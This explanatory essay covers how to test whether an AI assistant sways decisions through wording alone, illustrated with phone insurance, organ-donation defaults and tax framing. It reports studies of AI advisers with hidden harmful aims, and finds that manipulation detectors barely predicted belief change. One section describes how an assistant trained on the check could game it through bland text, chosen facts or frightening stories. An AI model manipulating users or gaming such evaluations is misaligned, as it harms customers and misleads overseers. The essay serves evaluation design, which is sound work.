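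I would not draw strong conclusions from the supplement result. Safety training on health may have held the model back, since participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable on that subject. The instruction to use tactics may also have changed what the model was willing to say and which facts it mentioned. An appeal to fear, for example, usually tells someone about a danger, so it rarely changes only the wording.

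Appeals to fear or guilt correlated with less movement towards the AI's position, while blaming an out-group or casting doubt on other sources of information correlated with more. An AI may resort to guilt when it is already failing to persuade someone, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

### Detecting manipulation and predicting its effects

If manipulative language reliably changed beliefs, an evaluator could read transcripts instead of running an experiment. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested whether existing detection methods make this possible. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. The AI had a harmful hidden aim in some conversations, a benign one in others, and none in the rest. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement before and after the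 conversation.

The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts that other teams had written for detecting manipulation, deception or persuasion. Of the nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was correlated with the size of the change in belief. The correlation was 0.137, which explains less than 2% of the variation in people's ranking by belief change. The scores for manipulative or untruthful language were all close to zero.

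The detectors may still recognise manipulative language despite this result, since a person can be the target of manipulation without changing her mind. The outcome was also noisy because it measured the size of a change in either direction, which included people who moved away from the AI's aim and people who gave a slightly different rating the second time.

Models did better when asked to predict a person's final rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46. But the models were given each person's first rating, which the detection prompts did not use. The first rating alone helps with prediction, because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can't go up much.

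Even identifying tactics is difficult in borderline cases. The automated judge in the Google DeepMind study agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples. It agreed with non-experts on only 57% of a set chosen to include hard examples. When experts reviewed a few of the hard ones, they agreed with the judge more than with the non-experts.

Telling users about tactics may still protect them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. Those who saw explanations of its tactics and aim during the conversation moved 78% less towards that aim. Because they saw both together, it is unclear which reduced the AI's influence. A user who learns that an adviser has a hidden aim has good reason to distrust everything it says, however it is worded.

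### Experiments that come close to changing only the words

In 2022, Hammaad Adam and colleagues published an experiment in which people received the same biased advice in two forms. The researchers asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to imagine working for a crisis hotline. Participants read summaries of calls about men in mental health emergencies and chose between sending medical help and contacting the police, which they were supposed to do only if there was a risk of violence.

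Some participants got advice from a biased AI system that favoured contacting the police more often when the man was African American or Muslim. One version of the system told them what to do, while the other flagged a risk of violence and left the decision to them. Without AI advice, people's decisions showed no bias. The instructions biased both clinicians and non-clinicians in the same direction as the system, but people who saw the flags decided much as they would have without advice.

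This is good evidence that the form of AI advice affects decisions, including those of experts. It is not quite a test of invariance, because the flag and the instruction may have conveyed different levels of risk. Under the hotline's rule, a participant who learned of any risk of violence could work out that she should contact the police. But a flag might mean a small risk, while an instruction implies one high enough to act on, so she could have had a reason to give the instruction more weight. The flag also left her to work out what to do, which may have made her look at the call more carefully.

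The flags led to better decisions than the instructions only because the system was biased. If it had been accurate, people who ignored its flags might have made worse decisions than people who followed its instructions. The researchers also wrote both versions themselves, so the experiment shows that wording can matter, but not that an AI would find the more influential version by itself.

Other experiments have varied how an AI expresses uncertainty. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with those answers less often and were correct more often overall. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The two kinds of phrase are close in meaning but not equivalent,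 because the first is about the system's knowledge and the second could be about medical knowledge in general.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people had more confidence in a language model's answer when its explanation was longer, even though answers with longer explanations were no more accurate. If the extra words added nothing useful, this is a clear effect of presentation. However, they measured confidence, and people can feel surer of an answer without acting differently.

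*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) compares the models with students, who chose between options worded as lives saved or lives lost and could open cards to learn more. Among decisions made after opening at most one card, the share of safe choices differed by 19 percentage points between the two wordings. But each topic appeared in only one wording, so the topics could have caused the difference. Also, the researchers wrote the wording, not an AI adviser.

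These studies make it plausible that an assistant can change decisions through wording alone, especially since equivalent wordings written by people do so in many experiments. However, none of the studies measures how much an AI can change decisions by choosing among equivalent wordings for their effect. This is a serious gap in the case for using the test on AI, because experiments that use researchers' own wordings do not show how well an AI would choose.

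### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment would give people a real choice with modest stakes, such as between two insurance policies for their phones, one of which they would actually receive. The researchers would write a short list of facts about both policies and several equivalent wordings of each. For example, "the insurer pays 9 out of 10 claims" could also be "the insurer refuses 1 in 10 claims". An AI would then try to get as many people as possible to choose policy A, with a different amount of freedom in each group:

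| Group | Facts | Wording | Invented share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of them | Chosen at random | 50% |
| 2 | All of them | Chosen by the AI | 56% |
| 3 | Chosen by the AI | Chosen at random | 61% |
| 4 | Chosen by the AI | Chosen by the AI | 68% |

The difference between groups 1 and 2 is the effect of the AI's wording alone, which is 6 points in these invented figures. The difference between groups 1 and 3 is the effect of its selection of facts. In group 4 the AI both selects the facts and words them, for a total effect of 18 points. Wording adds 7 points when the AI has also selected the facts, so on these figures it would account for about a third of the total effect.

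The AI would have to choose from the list instead of writing freely, because otherwise its recommendation might change along with its wording. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* found that models' own advice is sensitive to gain and loss wording, even with conversational paraphrases. A single message would also be easier to control than a conversation, in which people's questions would soon lead to different facts. Using one message would be less realistic but would probably keep most of the effect. In the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, one 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by about 7 points, and a conversation added about 3 more.

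The researchers would need roughly 1,100 people in each of groups 1 and 2 to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference between them, and about 4,300 in each to detect a 3-point difference. That is expensive but realistic, since the 2025 experiments had more than 76,000 participants.

The researchers could divide group 2 and tell the AI something about each person in one half. If the AI did better in that half, it would be matching wordings to people, which comparing the wordings' average effects could miss. The researchers could also tell some people in every group that the AI earns a commission on policy A, to see whether its wording works only when the advice seems impartial.

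## How to run the check

Suppose a phone shop's AI assistant helps customers choose between two insurance policies like those in the experiment just proposed, and the shop earns more from policy A. An outside team wants to know whether the assistant's wording affects which policy customers buy.

### Fix the decision and the facts

The team first writes down what it will measure. Participants choose policy A, policy B or neither, and the team records that choice instead of asking them to rate the policies.

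Next it lists the facts that every message will contain. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* provides a useful example, although it tested language models and not people. The paper recorded each scenario as a set of fields, such as the action under consideration, its possible benefit and downside, and the outcome whose probability would be reworded. It then generated every version from that record, so a fact was unlikely to appear in one version and not another. For the insurance policies, the list might contain the price, the share of claims the insurer pays and the time it takes to pay them.

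If the assistant is already in use, the team has to start from an answer it gave and list every claim in that answer, including any recommendation. The team doesn't add facts that the assistant left out, because the test keeps the choice of facts fixed.

### Write the alternative wordings

Most equivalent wordings come from a few kinds of change, and each has a way of going wrong:

| Change | First wording | Second wording | When the two are not equivalent |
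|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary shares | The insurer pays 90% of claims | The insurer refuses 10% of claims | It pays some claims in part |
| Gain and loss | You save $12 by paying yearly | You lose $12 by paying monthly | The $12 is a saving on some third way of paying |
| Order | A costs $8 and B costs $6 | B costs $6 and A costs $8 | "The first policy" appears later in the message |
| Units | $8 a month | $96 a year | Customers can cancel after three months |
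| Active and passive | The insurer refused 50 claims | 50 claims were refused by the insurer | The second wording drops "by the insurer" |

If the team can make each of the five changes independently, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible wordings. Testing them all would be expensive, so the team has to choose a few. It should include those that a salesperson would pick, because the test can only detect the effects of wordings it includes. The team should also settle the list before seeing any results, so that it can't keep only the wordings that give the answer it wants.

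### Check that they are equivalent

For each pair, a reviewer tries to describe a situation in which one message is true and the other false, checking both directions. If such a situation exists, the messages are not logically equivalent and the pair fails. For example, "some claims take more than a week" and "some but not all claims take more than a week" fail the check. The second implies the first, but if every claim takes more than a week, the first is true and the second is false.

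Many listeners would take these two messages to mean the same thing, because a speaker who knew that all claims were slow would normally say so. A pair can therefore fail the logical check even though people understand both messages the same way. Other pairs, such as "pays 90%" and "refuses 10%", pass the check but may lead people to different conclusions about what is typical. The team should ask a few readers what they infer from each message and report the answers with the results.

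Researchers sometimes treat wordings as equivalent when they aren't. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 23 language models whether they agreed with ethical decisions worded in four ways, including "should do it" and "should not do it". They counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. But someone who thinks the action is optional can disagree with both statements. They would score her as opposing the action under one wording and supporting it under the other, the greatest possible inconsistency, even though her view hadn't changed.

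*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses an even looser standard of equivalence. One of its rewordings changes "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate", though neither phrase implies the other. An AI quality check rated the paper's rewordings highly for preserving the facts, so a high score on such a check doesn't establish that two wordings are equivalent.

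*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* used a stricter human review. After software confirmed that the two probabilities in each pair added up to 100%, two people reviewed all 240 scenarios to confirm that each pair described the same decision, facts and consequences and that neither version contained extra words suggesting severity or approval. If a scenario failed, the researchers rewrote it and repeated both checks. The insurance team could copy this and have a third reviewer look only for counterexamples.

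An AI judge could screen many more pairs, but its answers may depend on how the team words the question. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI judges opposite questions about the same material, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. Every judge sometimes gave contradictory answers. The most consistent, GPT-5-mini, did so in 5.7% of cases on average, and two of the smallest models did so more than half the time. Llama models tended to say yes, while OpenAI's models tended to say no.

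None of those tasks involved judging equivalence, so the error rates may differ for this check. But as an easy precaution, the experiment suggests asking the judge both "do these messages mean the same?" and "do these messages differ in meaning?", and having a person review every pair for which its answers contradict each other. This won't catch a judge that is consistently wrong, so people should also review a random sample of the pairs for which its answers are consistent.

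### Assign people to wordings

The simplest design is to assign each participant one wording at random. Any systematic difference between the groups' choices then comes from the wording. This design can't show how many individuals would have chosen differently with another wording, since switches in opposite directions can cancel out.

Alternatively, the same people can see both wordings some weeks apart, half of them in each order. This can reveal switches in opposite directions. People also change their minds for other reasons, so another group has to see the same wording twice. If 12% of that group choose a different policy the second time, compared with 20% of those who see both wordings, the wording seems to explain about 8 percentage points of the switching, though nobody can tell which people switched because of it.

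Participants who are asked the same question twice may also remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which hides an effect of wording. And they can't make a real first purchase twice. The team could give them two similar decisions instead, but then a switch might reflect a difference between the decisions. *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* treats the equivalence of individual responses separately from the equivalence of averages and gives sample-size calculations for it in each design.

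For a first study, showing each framing to a separate group is usually better. Each person then sees the message as a customer would, once and without a hint that its wording matters.

### Measure the effect of ordinary rewording

Suppose that 58% of people choose policy A after reading "pays 90% of claims" and 50% do after reading "refuses 10%". The 8-point difference might come from the contrast between paying and refusing, or any rewording might have moved people about as much. To find out, the team also tests two bland paraphrases, such as "the insurer pays 90% of claims" and "of all claims, the insurer pays 90%".

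In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show that without this comparison, a language model's general sensitivity to wording can look like gender bias. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

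In one study, longer edits had larger effects. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, a small model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and 14% when a paraphrase altered 60%. The bland paraphrases should therefore change about as many words as the reframing does.

The baseline needs neutral paraphrases of the question as well as repeats of the same wording. Yang and colleagues reanalysed 24 combinations of model, question and edit from a study of medical advice. In 14 of them, the edit had a larger effect than repetition alone, but in 12 of those 14 its effect did not differ significantly from that of a paraphrase. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, while answers to gain and loss wordings disagreed 34.3% of the time. Randomness in the model's answers can't explain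 that gap, but the comparison doesn't show how often answers to two neutral paraphrases would have disagreed.

With people, the paraphrase baseline shows only whether the assistant's wording affects choices more than ordinary variation in language, which no speaker can avoid. If two bland paraphrases really do shift choices by 7 points, people are not invariant between them either, and an assistant could exploit that. A paraphrase can also change the meaning slightly, which may make the baseline too high, and the team could then miss a real framing effect.

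The comparison needs a large sample because both shifts contain sampling error. If about half the participants choose each policy, the team needs roughly 785 people in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between the shifts.

### Test for the absence of an effect

An experiment can fail to find a shift because there is none or because it has too few participants to detect one. Suppose 100 people read each wording, and 50% of one group and 60% of the other choose policy A. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 24 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no shift and with a very large one.

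With groups of that size, a real shift from 50% to 60% would produce a significant result only about 30% of the time. A company that treated every non-significant result as a pass could therefore pass most tests by recruiting very few people.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60% at the 5% significance level, the team needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.10² ≈ 385

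people per wording. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A slightly different formula in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives 388.

Showing that there is no important shift requires an equivalence test. The team chooses a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and runs two tests, one for each direction, to try to rule out a shift that large or larger. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that both tests pass at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The confidence level is 90% because each test allows a 5% error rate.

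If the true shift is zero and half the people choose each policy, the number needed per wording is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.05² ≈ 1,700.

The 1.28 replaces 0.84 because the test can now fail on either side, so the 20% chance of missing equivalence has to cover both. A stricter test that allows a 2.5% error on each side needs about 2,100 people per wording. Narrower margins need many more, about 4,800 per wording for a 3-point margin and about 10,700 for a 2-point margin. Showing that a real shift of 2 points lies within a 5-point margin takes about 3,400 per wording.

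These invented results show how the rule works with a 5-point margin:

| People per wording | Observed shift | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | −1.5 to 21.5 | Inconclusive |
| 1,700 | 2 points | −0.8 to 4.8 | Any shift is within the margin |
| 1,700 | 3 points | 0.2 to 5.8 | Inconclusive |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 0.8 to 3.2 | A real shift, but within the margin |
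| 1,700 | 9 points | 6.2 to 11.8 | The shift exceeds the margin |

The 3-point result doesn't pass because a shift of more than 5 points is still plausible, even though the result would be non-significant in an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level.

#### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the smallest shift that would matter, and *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting it in advance. If the assistant advises a million customers a year, a 5-point shift changes the number of purchases by 50,000. That might be tolerable for phone insurance but unacceptable for surgery.

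Passing the check can be meaningless if the margin is chosen carelessly. *Safety and validity of extracorporeal fenestration and in situ fenestration*, the plan for a trial of two ways of repairing the aorta, assumed that 3.8% of patients would die within 30 days and used a margin of 10 percentage points. This kept the trial small, at 77 patients per group before allowing for dropouts, but a death rate of 13% would have been within the margin.

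Elkins and Chun call a language model robust if its support for an action varies by less than 20 points across their wordings, and suggest that developers could require a variation of less than 30 points before release. If the 20-point limit were applied to people, the shift of about 10 points that DeKay found with fully described options would fall within it, while the usual 22-point shift in problems like the Asian disease problem would narrowly exceed it.

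#### Testing many wordings

With more than two wordings, chance alone spreads the results out. If ten groups of 385 people each read a different wording, and the wording has no effect, the highest and lowest shares will still differ by nearly 8 points on average. A team that reported this gap as the decision shift would wrongly conclude that the assistant was manipulating people.

An assistant passes a strict equivalence test only if every pair of wordings passes. This requirement makes a wrong failure or an inconclusive result much more likely, though not a wrong pass. With ten wordings and 1,700 people per wording, even a perfectly invariant assistant would rarely pass at a 5-point margin. The team should either recruit far more people or name a few important pairs in advance and limit its claim to those.

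### Three uses of the check

The same materials can be used to audit an assistant before release, to check it while someone is making a decision, or to run an experiment on how it chooses its words.

| Use | What it compares | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit before release | People's choices after equivalent versions of the assistant's answers | Finding answers whose wording matters | Covers few decisions and wordings |
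| Live check | One user's choice before and after she sees another wording | Protecting that user | Her second choice comes after two messages |
| Test of the assistant's choices | Its chosen wording and a randomly drawn one | Detecting wording picked for its effect | Depends on what the team draws from |

#### Before release

An audit of 20 decisions, with two wordings each and 1,700 people per wording, would need 68,000 participants. That is close to the size of the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, so most developers would have to test fewer decisions or accept a wider margin. They can save money by looking for large shifts first and running equivalence tests only on decisions where they want to claim that wording doesn't matter.

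The result applies only to the decisions tested. Even if thousands of people face the same choice between two policies, their answers can't show what would happen with a loan. To estimate how the assistant behaves more generally, the team has to treat its decisions as a sample too. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* does this by repeatedly drawing new sets from its 240 scenarios, keeping all the answers to each scenario together.

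#### While the user is deciding

In a live check, the assistant tells the customer that the insurer pays 90% of claims. If she chooses the policy, the system tells her before she pays that the insurer refuses the other 10%, and asks whether she still wants it. If she changes her mind, the first wording probably affected her choice. If she doesn't, she may just be sticking to a choice she already made.

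Showing both probabilities works better as a protection than as a measurement. It reduces framing effects in people, and *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* found the same in language models. Across 32 scenarios and three models, stating both probabilities cut the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as when the models answered a single wording repeatedly. Telling the models to work out the other probability themselves reduced the share only to 22.8%. If people respond the same way, a system should display both probabilities instead of advising users to think about framing.

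A separate program should write the second wording according to a fixed rule. If the assistant wrote it, it could secure a sale by picking a wording that confirmed the customer's choice. The check should also apply to every policy, because checking only purchases of policy B would push people towards A. Constant interruptions would be tiresome, so it makes sense to save the check for expensive or irreversible decisions.

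#### Testing how the assistant chooses

To test the assistant's choices, the team gives it a set of verified wordings and lets it pick one for each customer. A coin toss then decides whether the customer sees that wording or one drawn at random from the set. If more customers buy policy A when they see the assistant's picks than when they see the random ones, its choice of words favours A. This test also works when the assistant tailors its wording to each customer.

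Comparing the assistant's pick with a randomly drawn wording takes only two groups, however many wordings there are, but the draw will sometimes match the assistant's pick. With two wordings, this happens half the time. If the assistant's picks raise the purchase rate by 10 percentage points over the alternatives, the two groups will then differ by only 5 points, and the team will need about 1,570 people in each group to detect the difference. If the second group sees only wordings the assistant rejected, the groups will differ by the full 10 points, and about 385 people per group will be enough.

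It is unclear whether a random draw is a fair baseline. The result applies only to an assistant that chooses from a list. If the assistant normally writes freely, the team could have another system rewrite each answer, but someone would have to check every rewrite for missing facts. Even then, the assistant might choose differently when it knows its options come from a list.

### Simulated users

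Having a language model play the customers would save a developer from recruiting thousands of people, but recent evidence suggests that it would produce both false passes and false failures.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, had ten language models act as participants in 12 published experiments, including Tversky and Kahneman's framing study. People in the original study reversed their choices when the wording changed, but the simulated participants often preferred the sure option under both wordings. An evaluator who relied on simulated participants could conclude that the wording was harmless.

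Across all the experiments, when people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. When the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. Giving the model a detailed life story for each participant improved some results and worsened others, with little change on average.

The opposite error also occurs. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce 156 studies with simulated participants. The best model reproduced the direction and significance of 81% of the main effects. But where the original study found no significant effect, simulated participants produced one in up to 83% of cases, depending on the model. Some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, but that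 seems unlikely to explain so many.

Simulated customers may be especially poor at imitating how real people respond to sales pressure. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares them with real customers in 2,790 sales conversations with known outcomes. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for the real ones.

Advice from language models can be very sensitive to wording, which makes their stability as simulated participants more surprising. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, switching between gain and loss wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases overall, and in 21.6% to 63.3% depending on the model. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.6% of cases switched between "yes" and "no". In Elkins and Chun's audit, support for an action differed by an average of 52 points between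 the most and least favourable wordings, though their scoring probably inflates this figure.

*Framing Matters* reports that rewording changed an average of 28.6% of decisions across three small models. In one of them, rewording a scenario to emphasise particular values changed 39.9% of decisions, a plain paraphrase changed 18%, and more vivid wording of the options changed 17.4%. So the model's sensitivity depends on the kind of rewording as well as on the task, and a developer can't correct a simulation by multiplying every shift by a fixed number.

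Simulated users are still useful for planning. A team could use them to find confusing messages or to choose ten wordings out of 32 to try on people. If the simulation misses an important wording, the experiment will miss it too, so the team should add a few wordings chosen at random.

It can also combine simulated and human participants. In the simplest version of the calibration that Hullman and colleagues recommend, the team simulates a large group, runs the real experiment on a smaller one, and simulates the members of the smaller group as well. Then

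estimated shift = shift in the large simulation + (shift among real people − shift among their simulated counterparts).

If the average shift is 2 points in the large simulation, 9 among real people and 3 among their simulated counterparts, the corrected estimate is 2 + (9 − 3) = 8 points. The correction removes the simulation's average bias if the real participants represent the population of interest. It saves little money if the simulation predicts individuals badly, because the correction is nearly as uncertain as the human experiment alone.

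### Training a system to pass

Elkins and Chun suggest running their measure automatically before each release. A developer could do the same with the invariance test and then train the assistant to improve its score. The assistant might learn to describe insurance more evenly, but it could also raise its score without making customers any better off.

An assistant could pass the check by writing bland text. If it answers every question with the same table of prices and percentages, rewording the question changes little, but customers may not understand the table. The assistant would also stop giving useful hints, such as pointing out that an insurer refuses unusually many claims. To detect this, the team should test what customers have understood as well as what they buy.

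The assistant could also influence people through its choice of facts. It might mention policy A's high rate of paid claims and policy B's slow payments, and word both neutrally. Every equivalent version would then favour A to about the same extent. DeKay's results suggest that the choice of facts could influence people more than rewording does, so the team should also compare the answer with a fuller set of facts.

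Strong pressure can lower the score too. Suppose 60% of customers buy policy A after one wording and 50% after another, a shift of 10 points. The assistant then learns to add true but frightening stories about broken phones to both, and the figures rise to 96% and 95%. The shift is now 1 point, so the assistant may pass, although it sells the policy to almost everyone. The team should therefore track the overall share of customers who buy A and investigate if it jumps during training.

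Finally, the assistant could learn to pass the test without losing its other framing habits. If the developer always swaps percentages and reverses the order of the policies, training may remove those effects and leave others, such as giving A a longer description or a more attractive heading. *Framing Matters* reports that adjusting a language model's internal activity reduces the effect of three kinds of framing. Since the method targets those same three kinds, the result doesn't show that the model would resist a fourth.

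Keeping some wordings secret helps, particularly if new reviewers write them after training ends. An assistant whose shift is 2 points on the familiar wordings and 12 on the secret ones has learned to pass the test only on wordings it knows. The secret set loses its value once the developer uses its results to improve the assistant, so each release needs a new set.

Training with simulated customers would make this worse. If the simulated customers choose the same policy whatever the wording, every wording gets a perfect score, and the training does not discourage the assistant from using wordings that sway real people.

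## When no neutral wording exists

In the insurance team's example, 58% of people chose policy A after reading "pays 90% of claims", and 50% did after reading "refuses 10%". The 8-point difference could mean that the favourable wording inflates sales, or that the unfavourable wording puts off customers who would be better off with A.

To say that a wording distorts decisions, the team needs a baseline, which here means the share of customers who would choose A if nothing distorted their choice. Call that share *b*, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares who choose A after each wording. The distortions are *p*₁ − *b* and *p*₂ − *b*, and the difference between them is

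(*p*₁ − *b*) − (*p*₂ − *b*) = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

The baseline cancels out, so an experiment that measures only the shift can't recover it:

| Undistorted share choosing A | Effect of "pays 90%" | Effect of "refuses 10%" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 points too high | None |
| 54% | 4 points too high | 4 points too low |
| 58% | None | 8 points too low |
| 70% | 12 points too low | 20 points too low |

Whatever *b* is, at least one of the wordings must be off by at least half the shift, which is 4 points here.

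Some kinds of influence have an obvious baseline. A family that wants to save fuel can check its choice by arithmetic, and a researcher studying the effect of an irrelevant number can leave the number out. But no one can present facts without wording them. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions offer a substitute baseline, though someone still has to word the documents people read under them.

Another option is to use the customary wording. If every insurer quotes the share of claims it pays, customers can compare insurers easily and will read little into the choice of words. However, a wording may have become customary because it helps to sell things, which is why the card industry wanted shops to say "cash discount".

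### Naming one share, and putting something first

When two shares add up to 100%, a speaker who gives only one leaves the listener to work out the other. "The insurer pays 90% of claims" draws attention to the customers who get their money, and "the insurer refuses 10% of claims" draws attention to those who don't. An assistant could consistently give the larger share, or the one people usually quote, but neither rule would make the figure neutral.

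Order is harder to make neutral, because even an assistant that mentions everything has to mention something first. Listing policies alphabetically favours companies whose names come early in the alphabet, and listing the cheapest first suggests that price matters most. Putting the best policy first amounts to recommending it. A table has the same problem, because one policy has to go in the top row.

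Suppose 55% of customers choose A when it comes first and 47% do when it comes second. Alternating the order would give 51%, but the experiment gives no reason to think that 51% of customers really prefer A. Goldin and Reck likewise see little reason to believe that any order or default researchers observe leads everyone to choose what they most prefer.

### Defaults and organ donation

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. Changing the default changes the result of doing nothing, so it is not a rewording, but the person still has the same options. As with wording, there is no neutral baseline, because some default must apply whenever people can fail to choose.

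In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and to decide whether to be organ donors. 42% agreed to donate when they had to opt in, compared with 82% when they had to opt out. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can't explain much of the gap. A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79% agreed.

That third group looks like the missing baseline, and measured against it, the opt-in default would be the one that distorts people's choices. Requiring a choice has also been proposed as a policy. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Do Organ Donations Increase After the Switch to an Opt-out Default?* cites New Zealand, where people must say whether they want to be donors when they register for a driving licence. This avoids the implicit recommendation that a default can carry. But when Virginia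 required people to answer, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. The state still had to treat each of them as a donor or a non-donor, so it still needed a default for them.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and found that consent averaged about 98% in the seven with an opt-out system and 15% in the four with an opt-in system. Neither figure shows how many people want to donate, because each counts people who never made a decision.

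Later work questions how much the default affects donations themselves. Johnson and Goldstein had estimated that an opt-out system raises them by about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020) reviews experiments, comparisons between countries and studies over time. It concludes that consent, donation and transplantation are all higher under opt-out policies, though the default is one factor among many.

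Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, studied five places that switched to opt-out (Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales) and reached a different conclusion. The odds of donation were already rising by about 2.7% a year. Once the researchers allowed for this trend, which they say earlier studies of donation over time had not done, the switch made no clear difference. Their estimates ranged from a 6.6% fall in the odds to a 3.5% rise, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 16%. However, only five of the 39 opt-out countries they identified had usable data.

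One possible reason is that hospitals often still need the family's permission, and the family learns very little from the fact that a relative never opted out. A default can therefore greatly change what a register records but have far less effect on what happens. An evaluator who tests an assistant's defaults should check what people later use, keep or cancel, not only what they sign up for.

### Absolute and relative figures

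Suppose a drug lowers a patient's five-year stroke risk from 2% to 1%. An assistant can say that the drug halves her risk, or that it lowers it by 1 percentage point. "Halves" sounds much more impressive, but it would be just as true of a drug that lowered the risk from 40% to 20%, which would prevent 20 strokes per 100 patients instead of one.

An assistant that gives only the relative figure omits the base rate, which is the risk without the drug. "Halves your risk" is therefore not equivalent to "lowers your risk by 1 percentage point". The absolute reduction alone also omits the base rate, since a 1-point reduction could take the risk from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 39%.

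The statements become equivalent once the assistant adds that the risk without the drug is 2%, because the patient can then work out either figure from the other. The assistant still has to decide which figure to mention and which outcome to describe. The drug halves the risk of a stroke, but it raises the chance of avoiding one from 98% to 99%, a relative increase of only about 1%. Saying the risk falls "from 2% to 1%" is better than giving either figure alone because the patient can calculate the others from it, though it still describes the outcome as having a stroke rather than avoiding one.

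Taxes raise a similar problem. Under a flat tax of 20%, someone who earns $25,000 pays $5,000 and someone who earns $100,000 pays $20,000. The richer person pays four times as many dollars but the same percentage of income. McCaffery and Baron (2003), in *Framing and Taxation*, found that people wanted taxes to rise more steeply with income when they saw taxes in percentages rather than dollars.

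### A bonus for children or a penalty for having none

The economist Thomas Schelling used a tax example with his students in which both descriptions seem natural. The figures below are a case that McCaffery and Baron later tested:

| Couple's income | Tax without children | Tax with children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 | $33,000 | $30,000 | $3,000 |

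A government can describe the same tax bills in two ways. It can say that couples get a bonus for having children, and then it seems unfair that a rich couple's bonus is three times a poor couple's. It can also say that couples without children pay a surcharge, and then it seems fair, or even too lenient, that the rich couple pays a surcharge three times the poor couple's.

Schelling's students objected to giving the rich a larger bonus for having children, and then to charging the poor as large a penalty as the rich for not having them. Let *g*ᵣ be the difference that children make to a rich couple's tax and *g*ₚ the difference for a poor couple. People who want poor parents to get larger bonuses want *g*ₚ > *g*ᵣ. If they also want rich childless couples to pay larger penalties, they want *g*ᵣ > *g*ₚ, and no tax schedule can satisfy both.

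Calling the difference a bonus for parents treats the childless couple as normal, while calling it a penalty for childless couples treats the parents as normal. The law has to start its calculation somewhere, but neither household is the natural starting point.

McCaffery and Baron had 49 people rate the same tax bills under both descriptions. On average, they thought the bonuses gave too much to high earners and the surcharges took too much from low earners. Across the questions about children, 19 people showed this pattern for couples with one income and only one showed the reverse. Traub had earlier given a questionnaire to 219 employees of German firms and had not found the effect. But Kuehnhanss and Heyndels (2018) found it among 608 political decision-makers, who gave larger premiums for children to low-income families when the premiums were described as benefits, and to high-income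 families when they were described as tax differences. For a high-income couple, the premium averaged €132 as a benefit and €368 as a tax difference, according to FREE Policy Briefs.

The words themselves may carry information. Econlib's *Tax Rates, Surcharges, and Framing* suggests that people react to what they think the proposer intends, and someone who proposes a penalty may seem to want to punish the childless. This could explain why people dislike penalties in general, but it less easily explains why they change their minds about whether the rich or the poor should have the larger amount.

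An assistant could avoid both words and show only the tax bills, but the layout can still affect people's preferences. In another of McCaffery and Baron's experiments, 100 people compared ways of taxing couples in tables of plain dollar amounts. They favored taxing spouses separately more when the table put married couples beside unmarried couples than when it put one-earner couples beside two-earner couples. The first layout made it easy to see that marriage made no difference to the tax, while the second drew attention to the higher tax on one-earner couples.

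### Showing both frames

If no single wording is neutral, the assistant can give both the positive and the negative one. PIF, a British health information organisation, cites guidance that clinicians should give both figures, for example that a treatment succeeds for 97 out of 100 patients and fails for 3. When everyone gets both figures, the assistant cannot influence people by choosing one, although it still has to put one first.

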